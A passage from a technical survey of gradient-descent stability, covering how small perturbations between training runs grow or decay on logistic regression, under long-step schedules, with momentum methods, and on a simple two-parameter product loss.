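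With γ = 0.5, the bound 2/L is 4. If gradient descent starts at a = b = 0 with η = 8, the curvature across the path is initially 0.5, so the first step multiplies a small perturbation of b by −3. That step also moves a from 0 to 4, where the next factor is only −0.68. The factors for the third and fourth steps are −0.14 and 0.13. The perturbation triples in size on the first step, then shrinks to 4% of its original size by the end of the fourth.

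Gradient descent with large steps can diverge on a loss that flattens as a grows if the loss's slope has no upper limit. This happens when e⁻ᶻ replaces log(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Wu, Braverman and Lee show that, with γ below 1/4 and η at least 4, runs on this loss diverge if they start with |b| at least 1 and a between 0 and 2. The sign of b flips at every step and the loss goes to infinity.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, dropped the condition on the data and bounded how long the overshooting lasts. They assume that the feature vectors have length at most 1 and that some unit vector w gives z ≥ γ for every example, where γ > 0 is the *margin*. The loss may go up and down at first, but once it reaches 1/η it falls at every later step. For large η, the number of steps needed to reach 1/η is at most proportional to η.

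Perturbations can grow only until both the original and the perturbed run have reached the threshold loss of 1/η. The curvature of log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is never larger than its value, so the sharpness is never larger than the loss. Once the loss is down to 1/η, the sharpness is at most half of 2/η. The points with a loss of at most 1/η also form a convex region, so by the argument for smooth convex losses, two runs that have both entered it can't move further apart.

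Even then, the distance between two runs is limited. The proof by Wu, Bartlett and colleagues splits the change in a run's squared distance from a chosen reference point into a pull and an overshoot, much like the gradient proof of non-expansion. The reference point lies far out along the separating direction, about η/(2γ) from the origin. Every example pulls the run in that direction, and at that distance the extra pull is always enough to offset the overshoot. Any run that starts near zero therefore stays within a known distance of the reference point, and two such runs are at most roughly η/γ apart, plus a term that grows logarithmically with time.

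Overshooting also speeds up training. In the stable phase the loss falls like 1/(ηt), up to logarithmic factors, so a larger η gives a lower loss as long as enough steps remain. With a budget of T steps and η proportional to T, the final loss is of order 1/T². Wu, Bartlett and colleagues give a two-example dataset on which gradient descent can't do better than order 1/T if the loss never rises.

The unstable phase is usually much shorter than their bound. In *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, Wen, Wen and Teng (2026) proved that for n examples in d dimensions, with n and a sufficiently small margin held fixed, its worst-case length grows like log η raised to the power min(n − 2, d − 2). In two dimensions, the length is therefore bounded independently of η. Crawshaw and Liu had already shown this and conjectured that it holds in every dimension, which Wen and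 colleagues disproved. With three or more examples in three or more dimensions, an example that has almost stopped contributing to the gradient can repeatedly become important again. The loss may keep oscillating even after the model classifies every example correctly.

Tyurin (2025), in *From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm*, studied the limit as η goes to infinity. When |z| is large, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to −z for negative z and to zero for positive z, so in the limit each misclassified example contributes fully to the gradient and the others contribute nothing. The iterates divided by η approach those of the batch perceptron, which adds up the misclassified examples at each step and finds a separator in finitely many steps. Two perceptron runs that misclassify the same examples take the same step, so the gap between them grows by a factor of exactly 1. The gap changes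 only when an example is classified correctly in one run and incorrectly in the other, just as the gap between two runs on |x| changes only when they are on opposite sides of the kink.

### Non-separable data: two different bounds

If no w classifies every example correctly, and the feature vectors span the whole space, the loss has a single minimum at a finite point, so a run can no longer keep moving into ever flatter regions. In *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024) compare the familiar step-size limit 2/L, where L bounds the curvature everywhere, with 2/λ, where λ is the sharpness at the solution. The second limit can be far larger, but a step size below it guarantees convergence only for runs that start close enough to the solution.

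The table compares three small datasets in which each feature is a single number and every label is 1. Meng, Orvieto and colleagues use all three, and the factors follow from their formulas for the curvature.

| Features | 2/L | 2/λ | Step size η | Factor at w = 0 | Factor at the solution | Where runs end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 1, one −1 | 8 | 8 | 16 | −3 | −3 | Cycle of period 2, from almost every start |
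| 99 copies of 1, one −1 | 8 | 202 | 100 | −24 | 0.01 | The solution |
| 250 copies of 1, 200 of −1, 15 of 70 | 0.05 | 8.4 | 6.3 | −249 | −0.5 | The solution or a cycle of period 7 |

In the second dataset, a run from w = 0 jumps to 49 in one step, far past the solution at 4.6, and a small perturbation grows 24-fold. The loss is nearly linear at that distance, so the run moves back by about one unit per step for more than forty steps. The perturbation stays the same size during these steps and disappears once the run gets close to the solution. All runs end at the same point, even though the step size is more than twelve times 2/L.

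When the step size η passes 2/λ, the factor by which each step multiplies a small displacement from the solution passes −1, so the solution repels nearby runs and a cycle of period 2 appears around it. Meng, Orvieto and colleagues ran gradient descent from 1,024 starting points on two real datasets and found that larger steps led to cycles of increasingly long periods and eventually to chaos, a standard sequence called *period doubling*. In the chaotic regime, nearby runs separate exponentially until the gap between them is as wide as the region they move in, so the Lyapunov exponent is positive even though the loss is convex.

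A cycle can keep two runs apart without chaos. In the first dataset, with η = 16, runs end up alternating between about 3.83 and −3.83. Because the loss is symmetric, runs started at 0.001 and −0.001 remain mirror images of each other. Both reach the cycle but are always at opposite ends of it, so the initial gap of 0.002 becomes a permanent gap of about 7.7. Two runs started on the same side of zero, such as at 0.001 and 0.002, end up in step with each other, and the gap between them vanishes.

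### Cycles below the threshold at the solution

The more surprising results concern step sizes below 2/λ. In one dimension, Meng, Orvieto and colleagues prove that every run converges if η is at most 1/λ. Suppose the solution is positive. The curvature beyond it is lower than λ, so each step there multiplies the distance to the solution by a factor between 0 and 1, and the run approaches the solution without crossing it. A run that starts on the other side crosses the solution at most once.

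This argument fails for step sizes between 1/λ and 2/λ, because a run can cross back. For any multiple of 1/λ in this range, they construct a dataset on which some runs with that step size end in a stable cycle. The third dataset in the table is their example. When w is positive, the model classifies the dataset's 15 outliers at 70 correctly by a wide margin, so they add almost nothing to the gradient, or to the sharpness at the solution, w = 0.22. But if w drops below zero, the model misclassifies all of them, and together they push w up by about 14 in one step. The run then moves back towards the solution, overshoots it and is pushed up again. The values of w in the cycle are roughly 14.5, 11.8, 9.1, 6.4, 3.8, 1.2 and −0.1.

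The solution and the cycle both attract nearby runs. Each step near the solution halves a small perturbation, and each full pass around the cycle reduces one to about 0.15 of its size. A run that starts at w = 0.5 converges to the solution at 0.22, but a run that starts at w = 1 joins the cycle, so the gap between them grows from 0.5 to as much as 14 and never closes. The set of points from which runs reach the solution has a boundary somewhere between these two starts. Two runs that start on opposite sides of that boundary can begin arbitrarily close together and still end far apart, so the growth factor has no upper limit.

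If η were at most 2/L, gradient descent would be non-expansive, so the distance between a run and the solution could never increase and no second attractor could exist. The loss is convex and the sharpness at the solution is well below 2/η, but the curvature exceeds that threshold away from the solution. At w = 0, the outliers raise the curvature to about 40, while 2/η is 0.32.

Meng, Orvieto and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, for every step size below 2/λ, however small, there is a dataset on which gradient descent has a stable cycle. With η = 0.4/λ, the run can't overshoot the solution along either axis of the original data, so one set of outliers isn't enough and they add two. One set pushes the run sideways and the other sends it back to where it started, producing a cycle of period 13. This is consistent with the convergence guarantee below 2/L, because the outliers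 make L much larger than λ.

It is less clear how often this matters in practice. On the two real datasets, whose features lie between −1 and 1, every run with a step below 2/λ appeared to converge. The constructed datasets rely on a few very large examples, which raises the question of whether cycles disappear if all examples have the same length.

Meng, Goujaud and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression*, found that in one dimension every run converges for every η below 2/λ. This remains true if the largest example is up to four times the size of the smallest. The distance to the solution may still grow in a single step, as in the jump from 0 to 49 above, but the gradient shrinks at every step.

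In two dimensions, giving every example the same length doesn't guarantee convergence. Their counterexample has 800 copies of (1, 0), one copy of (−1, 0), and four copies each of (0.28, 0.96) and (0.28, −0.96), all labelled 1. These examples all have length 1, but almost all of them point in the same direction. With η about 1.88/λ, runs from some starting points converge, while others alternate forever between two points that mirror each other across the horizontal axis. For smaller multiples of 1/λ, they take one of the earlier two-dimensional datasets and pad its short examples with extra coordinates until all have length 1. This preserves the cycle but may need thousands of dimensions. They ran a version with 5,000 dimensions at η = 0.95/λ and again found a cycle of period 13.

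They prove that gradient descent converges from every starting point for all η below 2/λ if the examples are instead spread uniformly over the sphere and the loss is averaged over the whole distribution rather than a finite sample. So below 2/λ, convergence seems to depend on the starting point only when the data are quite unusual, but nobody has yet found a general test that rules out this dependence in higher dimensions.

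### Mixing long and short steps

A step above the bound can also be harmless if the next step shrinks the perturbation by a larger factor than the first step enlarged it. At curvature 20, where the bound is 0.1, a step of 0.15 multiplies a perturbation by −2 and a step of 0.045 multiplies it by 0.1, so the two steps together multiply it by −0.2.

This works only if the curvature is still 20 at the second step. If it has dropped to 0, the second factor is 1 and the product is −2. The curvature can drop this way with the Huber loss, a parabola with straight arms. Suppose the parabola has curvature 20 and a run starts nine tenths of the way from the centre to its edge. The long step takes the run well out on the straight arm on the other side, and the short step leaves the doubled perturbation unchanged.

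On a quadratic the Hessian never changes, so the product of the factors is known in advance and doesn't depend on their order. David Young used this in 1953 to find the best possible sequence of steps for quadratics whose curvatures lie in a known range. The steps are the inverses of the roots of a Chebyshev polynomial, which stays as small as possible over that range. Altschuler and Parrilo (2023), in *Acceleration by Stepsize Hedging I*, describe this as hedging, because mixing short and long steps avoids the worst results of short steps on flat directions and long steps on steep ones.

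They also worked out the best pair of steps for strongly convex losses in general. The table uses their formulas to show the largest factor by which the distance to the minimum can change over two steps, for losses with curvature between 1 and 20.

| Pair of steps | Quadratic losses | All losses in the class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.095, 0.095 (best constant step) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.058, 0.264 (Chebyshev) | 0.69 | Above 1, in either order |
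| 0.070, 0.149 (Altschuler and Parrilo) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Chebyshev pair of step sizes is best on quadratics but unsafe on other convex losses. Suppose the minimum is at 0 and the curvature is 20 to its right and 1 to its left. If the long step comes first, a run that starts at 1 moves to −4.3, and the short step only brings it back to −4.0. Altschuler and Parrilo's pair uses a smaller long step, and the short step has to come first.

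Their guarantee covers the distance to the minimum, but the distance between two runs can still grow for a while. For example, suppose a loss has curvature 20 within 0.45 of the minimum and curvature 1 further out. A run that starts at distance 1 takes its short step where the curvature is 1 and its long step where it is 20. These steps multiply the gap to a neighbouring run by 0.93 and −1.98, so the gap grows by a factor of 1.8, although both runs are closer to the minimum after both steps. The gap can't grow indefinitely, because both runs converge to the same point.

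For longer runs on convex losses, Altschuler and Parrilo's *silver schedule* repeats the pattern at every scale. In units of 1/L, its first eight steps are 1.41, 2, 1.41, 3.41, 1.41, 2, 1.41 and 6.83. The bound is 2, so every fourth step exceeds it. The largest steps grow without limit but become rarer. At maximum curvature, the eighth step multiplies a perturbation by −5.8. With this schedule, reaching an error ε takes about ε⁻⁰·⁷⁹ steps, compared with ε⁻¹ for a constant step (Altschuler and Parrilo, 2026, *Stepsize Hedging*). Some steps increase the error, so the proof analyzes the steps together, by combining co-coercivity inequalities between different points on the run. These inequalities limit how much the curvature of a convex loss can change along the way.

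Shortly before, Grimmer (2023), in *Provably Faster Gradient Descent via Long Steps*, had shown that repeating patterns of up to 127 steps, including some steps too long to guarantee descent, improve the rate by a constant factor. To build the longest pattern, Grimmer joined two copies of a 63-step pattern with a new long step and shrank the older long steps by hand. The proofs use semidefinite programming. Grimmer, Shu and Wang (2023), in *Accelerated Gradient Descent via Long Steps*, then obtained an improvement that grows with the length of the run, but is smaller than the silver schedule's. Altschuler and Parrilo conjectured that no schedule fixed in advance has a better rate than theirs. The titles of two later papers, *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent* (2026) and *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent* (2026), indicate that this is true or nearly true.

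Even on quadratics, the order of the steps matters if the perturbation arrives partway through the run, because only the remaining steps affect it. *Acceleration via Fractal Learning Rate Schedules* (Agarwal, Goel and Zhang, 2021) studies this for long Chebyshev schedules, in which almost half the steps exceed the bound when the range of curvatures is wide. Taking the longest steps one after another greatly amplifies a perturbation in the direction of highest curvature. With curvatures from 1 to 20, each of these steps multiplies its size by up to 19, so three in a row can multiply it by almost 7,000.

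An older *fractal* ordering prevents this by spreading out the long steps. If eight steps are numbered from longest to shortest, their order is 1, 8, 4, 5, 2, 7, 3, 6. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if every step adds an error of limited size, the accumulated error has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the schedule. If the order is reversed, a perturbation made at the start never exceeds its original size, despite the steps above the bound.

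These guarantees again hold only for quadratics. In a simulation on the convex loss log cosh(x) + 0.01x², gradient descent with the fractal schedule failed to converge. The curvature of this loss is 1.02 at the centre and close to 0.02 far out, so a step size suited to the flat outer regions can be too large near the centre.

### Step sizes that depend on the current point

All the schedules so far are fixed in advance, so two runs use the same step size at each iteration. Many other methods choose the step size using the current gradient. The classic example is *steepest descent with exact line search*, which moves along the negative gradient to the point where the loss is lowest. Even on a quadratic, neighbouring runs of this method can use very different step sizes.

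Suppose two runs on a quadratic with curvatures 20 and 1 start at (0, 1) and (0.05, 1), and each uses the step size that minimizes the loss along its gradient. The first run's gradient lies entirely in the shallow direction, so its step size is 1 and it lands exactly on the minimum. The second run's gradient is (1, 1), so its step size is 0.095 and it lands at (−0.045, 0.905). The distance between the runs grows from 0.05 to 0.91, a factor of 18. If both had used a step size of 0.095, it would have shrunk to 0.045.

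In general, if the runs are at x and y and take steps ηₓ and ηᵧ, the difference between them after one update on a quadratic is

(I − ηₓH)(x − y) − (ηₓ − ηᵧ)∇f(y).

The last term is absent when the steps are equal. Otherwise, it makes the update nonlinear even though the gradient is linear, so chaos becomes possible on a loss where no fixed schedule could produce it.

*The chaotic nature of faster gradient descent methods* (van den Doel and Ascher, 2012) studies these methods on least-squares problems, whose losses are convex quadratics. According to a summary by Meng, Orvieto and colleagues, an occasional very long step can make convergence much faster, but the method can behave chaotically if these steps are too long.

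In the two-dimensional example, exact line search makes the ratio between the two components of the gradient alternate between two values, and the run follows a regular zigzag. The Barzilai–Borwein method, a faster variant, instead uses the step that exact line search would have used one iteration earlier. A run that has almost lost its steep component then takes a long step, which magnifies what is left of that component by a factor of up to 19. The steep component soon dominates the gradient, the steps become short again and the component shrinks. How much of it remains determines when the next long step comes and how long it is, which suggests how a tiny difference between two runs can change the whole later sequence of steps. If both runs converge, the gap between their parameters eventually disappears, and any chaos is in the directions and sizes of their steps along the way.

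## Momentum on convex losses: growth even with small steps

The guarantee for plain gradient descent on smooth convex losses does not carry over to momentum methods. These keep a *velocity* v, a weighted sum of past gradient steps in which older steps count for less. Polyak's *heavy-ball* method, from 1964, updates the velocity and then moves by it:

v → βv − η∇f(x), then x → x + v.

The momentum coefficient β is at least 0 and below 1, and 0.9 is a common choice. Nesterov's method, from 1983, differs only in where it measures the gradient. It looks ahead to the point that the old velocity would reach on its own:

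v → βv − η∇f(x + βv), then x → x + v.

With β = 0, both reduce to plain gradient descent. Momentum is used because it can speed up convergence. On smooth convex losses, plain gradient descent with a constant step is guaranteed to bring the loss to within order 1/T of its minimum after T steps. Nesterov's method with a suitable schedule for β improves this to order 1/T², the best possible rate for methods that use only gradients.

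### The largest stable curvature

On a quadratic, each method diverges if the sharpness exceeds a certain limit. Cohen and colleagues give the limits for both kinds of momentum.

| Method | Largest stable curvature | At β = 0.9, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 2/η | 20 |
| Heavy ball | (2 + 2β)/η | 38 |
| Nesterov | (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β)) | 13.6 |

At the stability limit, a perturbation keeps its size and flips sign at every step. Suppose it has just moved from 1 to −1. Momentum would carry it a further 2β in the same direction, so the gradient step must move it back by 2 + 2β to return it to 1. Heavy ball evaluates the gradient at −1, where the gradient step has size ηλ, so the limit is ηλ = 2 + 2β. Nesterov's method evaluates it at −1 − 2β, where the gradient step is 1 + 2β times as large, so it reaches the limit at a smaller curvature.

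2/η is therefore the wrong threshold for a network trained with momentum, such as Belrose and Scherlis's digit classifier. The momentum limits also give a weaker guarantee than 2/η gives for plain gradient descent. If a quadratic's curvature is positive and below the momentum limit, a perturbation eventually dies out, but it may grow first.

### Growth before decay

Two runs with momentum can differ in velocity as well as in position. Let d be the difference in position along an eigenvector with curvature λ, and u the difference in velocity. One heavy-ball step gives

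new d = (1 − ηλ)d + βu,
new u = −ηλd + βu.

The matrix of this map is not symmetric, and its eigenvalues can be complex. If they all lie inside the *unit circle* (their absolute values are below 1), repeated steps shrink every perturbation to zero in the long run, but the eigenvalues do not bound how much a single step can enlarge a perturbation.

Take β = 0.9 and ηλ = 3.5, which is below the heavy-ball limit of 3.8. Both eigenvalues have absolute value 0.95, yet one step can stretch some combinations of position and velocity by a factor of 4.5. A perturbation of 1 with zero initial velocity becomes

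−2.5, 3.1, −2.71, 1.55, −0.03, −1.34, 2.17, −2.27, …

The first step is the same as in plain gradient descent, because there is no velocity yet. On the second step, the perturbation would reach 6.25 under plain gradient descent, but the velocity from the first step opposes the gradient step and limits it to 3.1. The oscillations then shrink slowly, and from step 20 onwards the perturbation stays below its original size.

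Heavy ball can also magnify a perturbation when ηλ is below 2. At ηλ = 1.5, plain gradient descent takes a perturbation of 1 to −0.5 and then to 0.25. Heavy ball with β = 0.9 takes it to −0.5 and then to −1.1, because part of the velocity from the first step carries over into the second. If the perturbation is in the velocity, growth can occur even in a flat direction. With λ = 0 and the same β, a velocity difference of 1 moves the positions apart by 0.9, then by another 0.81, and so on, for a total of 9. This growth does not depend on the step size.

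*Transient growth of accelerated optimization algorithms* (2021) analyses this effect for both methods on strongly convex quadratics. The size of the peak and the time to reach it both grow with the square root of the *condition number*, the ratio L/γ of the largest curvature to the smallest. When heavy ball uses the settings that converge fastest, a perturbation of 1 in the steepest direction peaks at 3.7 after 4 steps for a condition number of 100, at 11.6 after 15 steps for 1,000, and at 36.8 after about 50 steps for 10,000.

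### Nesterov's method on quadratics

In *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent*, Attia and Koren (2021) study how far apart two runs of Nesterov's method can end if they start a distance ε apart. They assume η is at most 1/L, half the bound for plain gradient descent. The momentum coefficient at step t is βₜ = (t − 1)/(t + 2), which is 0 at the first step, 0.75 at the tenth and 0.97 at the hundredth.

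On a convex quadratic, the gap after T steps is at most 4Tε. Along each eigenvector it follows the rule

new gap = A × (gap + βₜ × (gap − previous gap)),

where A = 1 − ηλ lies between 0 and 1 and never changes. The expression in brackets is the gap between the two look-ahead points. Attia and Koren show that the worst case has momentum coefficients at the ends of the range from −1 to 1, and that it reduces to repeating a single matrix with every coefficient equal to 1. That matrix has no eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value, so its powers grow at most linearly. The case A = 1 shows why growth can be linear: with no curvature and no loss of velocity, a velocity difference adds the same amount to the gap at every step. Attia and Koren leave open whether a change in the starting point alone can produce linear growth.

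When one training example is replaced, the known rate on quadratics is exact. Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, bound the resulting change in any example's loss by 4ηG²T²/n for Nesterov's method, compared with 2ηG²T/n for plain gradient descent. Even a linear loss produces the T² growth, because the replaced example changes the gradient by the same small amount at every step and the velocity difference keeps building up as βₜ approaches 1. After 100 steps, the two runs are about 13 times as far apart as with plain gradient descent.

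In heavy ball with a fixed β, the weight on old steps decays faster, and the velocity difference levels off. Chen and colleagues proved a bound proportional to T/n on quadratics for small enough steps, with a larger constant than for plain gradient descent. They conjectured that their bounds for heavy ball and Nesterov's method hold on all smooth convex losses. Attia and Koren disproved the conjecture for Nesterov's method.

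### Three steps that magnify the gap

On other convex losses, A can change from step to step, and alternating between harmless values can cause exponential growth. In Attia and Koren's example, the momentum coefficient is fixed at 0.9. Two steps with no curvature (A = 1) alternate with one step at ηλ = 1 (A = 0). If the state consists of the current gap and the previous one, the matrices for the three steps multiply to

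[0, 0; 1, 0] × [1.9, −0.9; 1, 0] × [1.9, −0.9; 1, 0] = [0, 0; 2.71, −1.71],

where a semicolon separates the rows. To see what the product does, start just after a steep step, when the current gap is 0 and the previous gap was 1.

1. On the first flat step, the runs are at the same position but have different velocities. The gap becomes −0.9.
2. On the second flat step, the remaining velocity difference takes the gap to −1.71.
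3. The steep step closes the gap completely. But closing a gap of 1.71 in one step leaves the runs with a velocity difference of 1.71, whereas the cycle began with a difference of 1.

Each cycle therefore multiplies the difference by −1.71, which is a factor of about 1.2 per step in magnitude. Attia and Koren give the per-step factor as at least 1.15. After 30 steps the difference is 214 times as large. Repeating either kind of step alone could not produce this growth, because flat steps let the velocity difference decay and steep steps soon remove the difference altogether. Plain gradient descent with the same curvatures would leave the difference unchanged on flat steps and remove it permanently on the first steep step.

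### A loss that produces the growth

The example picks the curvatures by hand. An actual loss must have the right curvature wherever the runs are, and it is not obvious that a convex function can. Attia and Koren construct a one-dimensional convex function that does.

Attia and Koren begin with a straight downhill slope, −Gx, and start one run at 0 and the other at ε. Both move right and pick up speed, and the gap stays at ε because the slope is the same everywhere. They then pause the runs and add curvature L to the loss in the short interval between the two look-ahead points. The slope is now gentler for the run in front, so the run behind gets a larger push. On the flat stretch that follows, the run behind overtakes the other and pulls away. Once the gap is at least three times its earlier size, they add another curved interval between the runs, and the roles reverse.

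Each new interval lies ahead of every point the runs have reached, so adding it does not change the earlier steps. By this time the runs also move fast enough to cross each interval in one step. The curvature therefore affects the gap only at the chosen moments.

Each curved interval reduces the slope beyond it, and Attia and Koren stop adding them before the slope falls to half its original steepness. They then add a parabola that leads to a flat floor, which gives the loss a minimum. Both runs reach the floor and coast along it with the same loss, but their parameters stay at least G/(3L) apart. The final gap does not depend on how small ε was.

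After the first interval, the gap at least triples every 10/(ηL) steps, rounded up. At η = 1/L, that is every ten steps. With G = L = 1, an initial gap of one millionth grows to at least a third within about 175 steps. With a step size ten times smaller, the gap still at least triples, but every 100 steps. Within each interval the gap rises and falls and can pass through zero, so its size at a single step can be misleading.

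Attia and Koren also prove that the gap never exceeds ε(1 + ηL3ᵀ⁻¹). So growth is at most exponential, but for very small steps this upper bound is far above the growth in their construction.

Attia and Koren use the same loss to answer the question about replaced examples. They choose the data so that replacing one example separates the runs by an amount of order 1/n on the first step, after which both runs follow the bad loss. With a million examples and η = 1/L, the loss on some example can differ between the runs by G²/(3L) after about 750 steps. With plain gradient descent, the difference after the same number of steps is at most 0.0015G²/L.

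| Method and loss | Gap after T steps from an initial gap ε | Effect of replacing one of n examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, smooth convex | At most ε | At most of order T/n |
| Nesterov, convex quadratic | At most 4Tε | At most of order T²/n |
| Nesterov, smooth convex | Can grow exponentially in T | Can grow exponentially in T |

The last row describes a worst case. The loss depends on the step size, the starting points and ε, and its curved intervals are exactly where the runs will land. Attia and Koren do not show that ordinary data produce such losses.

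### Strong convexity

On a strongly convex loss, Nesterov's method converges to the only minimum from any starting point, so the gap between two runs eventually shrinks to zero. Attia and Koren leave this case aside for that reason. But Yuan and Ma (2020) had already shown in *Federated Accelerated Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the gap can grow exponentially first. They prove that for any condition number of at least 25 and any K, there is a strongly convex loss with that condition number on which a small enough gap grows by a factor of at least 1.02ᴷ, up to a constant, over 3K steps.

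The starting gap between the two runs may have to be extremely small for this growth to occur. With a condition number of 25 and η = 1/L, the theorem gives roughly sevenfold growth over 300 steps. By then, both runs are within about 10⁻¹⁴ of the minimum, as a fraction of their starting distance from it. A gap that has grown sevenfold by that point must have started even smaller, close to the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. Losses with much larger condition numbers leave more room for visible growth because runs on them converge more slowly.

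The result also limits a standard method of proof, which uses a *Lyapunov function* to combine the differences in position and velocity into one number that never rises. Li and Daescu (2026), in *A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability*, construct a quadratic Lyapunov function for Nesterov's method along a single eigenvector of the Hessian. If one quadratic function worked for every sequence of curvatures between γ and L, it would cap the growth at a fixed multiple. The growth in Yuan and Ma's result is unbounded, so no such function exists when the condition number is 25 or more.

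For heavy ball, even strong convexity may not bring the runs together. Attia and Koren cite Lessard, Recht and Packard (2016), who found a strongly convex loss on which heavy ball can cycle forever. The loss has its minimum at 0 and curvature 25, except between 1 and 2, where the curvature is 1. With η = 1/9 and β = 4/9, the best settings for quadratics with curvatures from 1 to 25, ηλ is at most 2.78, below the heavy-ball limit of 2.89. With zero initial velocity, a run that starts at 0.5 converges to the minimum, but one that starts at 1 ends up cycling through about 0.65, −1.80 and 2.12.

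The curvature is 25 at all three points of the cycle, so small perturbations of the cycle die out, as they do near the minimum. The growth factor therefore has no upper limit for two runs that start on opposite sides of the boundary between converging to the cycle and converging to the minimum, as with the stable cycles in logistic regression.

### Accelerated methods that avoid the growth

Yuan and Ma needed to control this growth because they study training on many machines. Each machine updates its own copy of the parameters for K steps, then all switch to the average. If the copies drift apart too quickly, averaging works poorly. Their method can be adjusted between plain gradient descent and full acceleration, and they reduce the acceleration as K increases. This keeps the exponential factor in their bound below a constant, so the drift between averages grows at most linearly. In their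 tests on regularised logistic regression, a fully accelerated version was less robust to infrequent averaging.

Attia and Koren had asked in 2021 whether any method could keep Nesterov's rate of 1/T² without the exponential growth. Attia and Koren (2022), in *Uniform Stability for First-Order Empirical Risk Minimization*, answer yes, up to logarithmic factors. Their procedure works in rounds:

1. Add a penalty (α/2)‖x − x₀‖² to the loss, where x₀ is the starting point. This makes the loss strongly convex.
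2. Run Nesterov's method, with restarts, until it is very close to the minimum of the penalised loss.
3. Output that point, halve α and begin the next round.

Strong convexity makes the runs converge quickly, so the extra accuracy requires only a logarithmic factor more steps. Any growth during a round has almost vanished by the end, so the output depends mainly on where the penalised minimum lies. Replacing one training example moves that minimum by an amount of order G/(αn). Since α falls to order L/T² after T steps, the effect on the loss is of order G²T²/(Ln), the same dependence on T and n as for Nesterov's method on quadratics.

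The procedure also keeps the outputs of two runs no further apart than their starting points, except for the small error left by stopping each round early. This is because the minimizer of a convex loss plus this penalty is a non-expansive function of x₀, which is a standard result.

A method this fast can't make the effect of a replaced example much smaller. Chen and colleagues prove that, for n examples, the sum of the worst-case distance from the minimum loss and the worst-case effect of a replaced example is at least of order 1/√n. If the distance falls like 1/T² for every n and the effect is proportional to 1/n, the effect must therefore grow at least like T². Attia and Koren's procedure achieves this tradeoff except for logarithmic factors in its speed, and they leave open whether those can be removed.

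## Fitting a product of two numbers: the simplest non-convex case

The loss

f(u, v) = ½(uv − y)²

measures how closely the product of two parameters matches a target y. It describes a linear network with two layers and one unit in each. The network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and training should make uv equal to y. This loss isn't convex, and perturbations can grow on it for two separate reasons. Negative curvature magnifies them at any step size, and positive curvature above 2/η magnifies them when the steps are too long.

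### The saddle and the curve of minimisers

Let r = uv − y be the error. The gradient is (rv, ru) and the Hessian is

H = [v², 2uv − y; 2uv − y, u²].

Suppose y is positive. At the origin the gradient is zero, and the Hessian has eigenvalue −y along (1, 1) and +y along (1, −1). The origin is therefore a *saddle*, where the loss falls along (1, 1) and rises along (1, −1).

The minimisers are the points with uv = y, which form a hyperbola with one branch where both parameters are positive and one where both are negative. At a minimiser, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and u² + v². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the loss stays at zero, and u² + v² is the sharpness. With y = 1, the sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and about 25 at (5, 0.2), and it grows without limit further along the curve. The loss is therefore not L-smooth for any L, and no step size satisfies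 the bound everywhere.

The loss isn't convex around its minimisers either. One eigenvalue of the Hessian is negative wherever uv is above y or below y/3, so negative curvature begins immediately on one side of the curve of minimisers, uv = y.

### Growth from negative curvature

With y = 1 and η = 0.1, each step near the origin multiplies a difference along (1, 1) by 1.1, so after 50 steps it is about 117 times as large. A difference along (1, −1) is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, so it shrinks. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps to 100 slightly increases the total growth along (1, 1), to a factor of about 132, even though the factor per step drops to 1.05. As the step size approaches zero, with its product with the number of steps held at 5, the total growth approaches e⁵, or about 148.

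This growth lasts only while the runs are near the saddle. A run that starts at (ε, ε) with small ε and takes small steps stays on the diagonal and converges to (1, 1). The curvature along the diagonal is 3u² − 1, which becomes positive once u passes 0.58. Until then, a tiny perturbation along the diagonal grows, reaching about 0.38/ε times its original size. It then shrinks towards zero as the perturbed and unperturbed runs converge to the same minimiser.

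If the second run starts at (−ε, −ε) instead, it converges to (−1, −1). The distance between the runs grows by a factor of 1/ε, or 1000 when ε = 0.001, and never shrinks again. The line u = −v separates the starting points that lead to the two branches, and runs that start on it converge to the saddle. For two starts on opposite sides of this line, the growth factor has no upper limit, as with the stable cycles in logistic regression.

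### Growth from curvature above 2/η

At a minimiser, each step multiplies a small perturbation across the valley by 1 − η(u² + v²), so the minimiser is stable only if u² + v² is below 2/η. Since (|u| − |v|)² is never negative, u² + v² is at least 2|uv|, which equals 2|y| at a minimiser. If η|y| is greater than 1, this lower bound exceeds 2/η, so even the flattest minimisers are unstable.

For shorter steps, part of the curve is stable. With y = 1 and η = 0.1, the threshold is 20, so (1, 1) is stable and (5, 0.2) is not. A run that starts exactly at (5, 0.2) stays there. A second run starts at (5, 0.201). Its error changes sign and grows by about half at each step, and exceeds 4 after about 18 steps. The error then shrinks, and the run converges to about (3.57, 0.28), where the sharpness is 12.8. The gap between the runs has grown from 0.001 to 1.43.

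The second run moves to a flatter minimiser because of a simple identity. One step changes the imbalance between the parameters, u² − v², to

(1 − η²r²)(u² − v²).

Infinitely small steps would preserve the imbalance, but large errors reduce it. Among minimisers, a smaller imbalance means a lower sharpness. Hofmann (2026) shows in *The Map Behind the Flow* that a run starting slightly above the threshold ends about as far below it. In the matrix factorisation experiments of *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (2021), larger steps also led to more balanced factors, until the steps were so large that training diverged.

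With products of more numbers, the sharpness can end much closer to the threshold. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied a product of four numbers that start as two equal pairs. They proved that, for small enough η, runs that start in a sizeable region end with sharpness between 2/η − 20η/3 and 2/η. They attribute the difference to higher-order terms in the update, which the product of two numbers lacks.

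### The double well and period doubling

If y = 1 and both parameters start at the same value w, they stay equal. Each then follows gradient descent on the one-parameter loss

w⁴/4 − w²/2,

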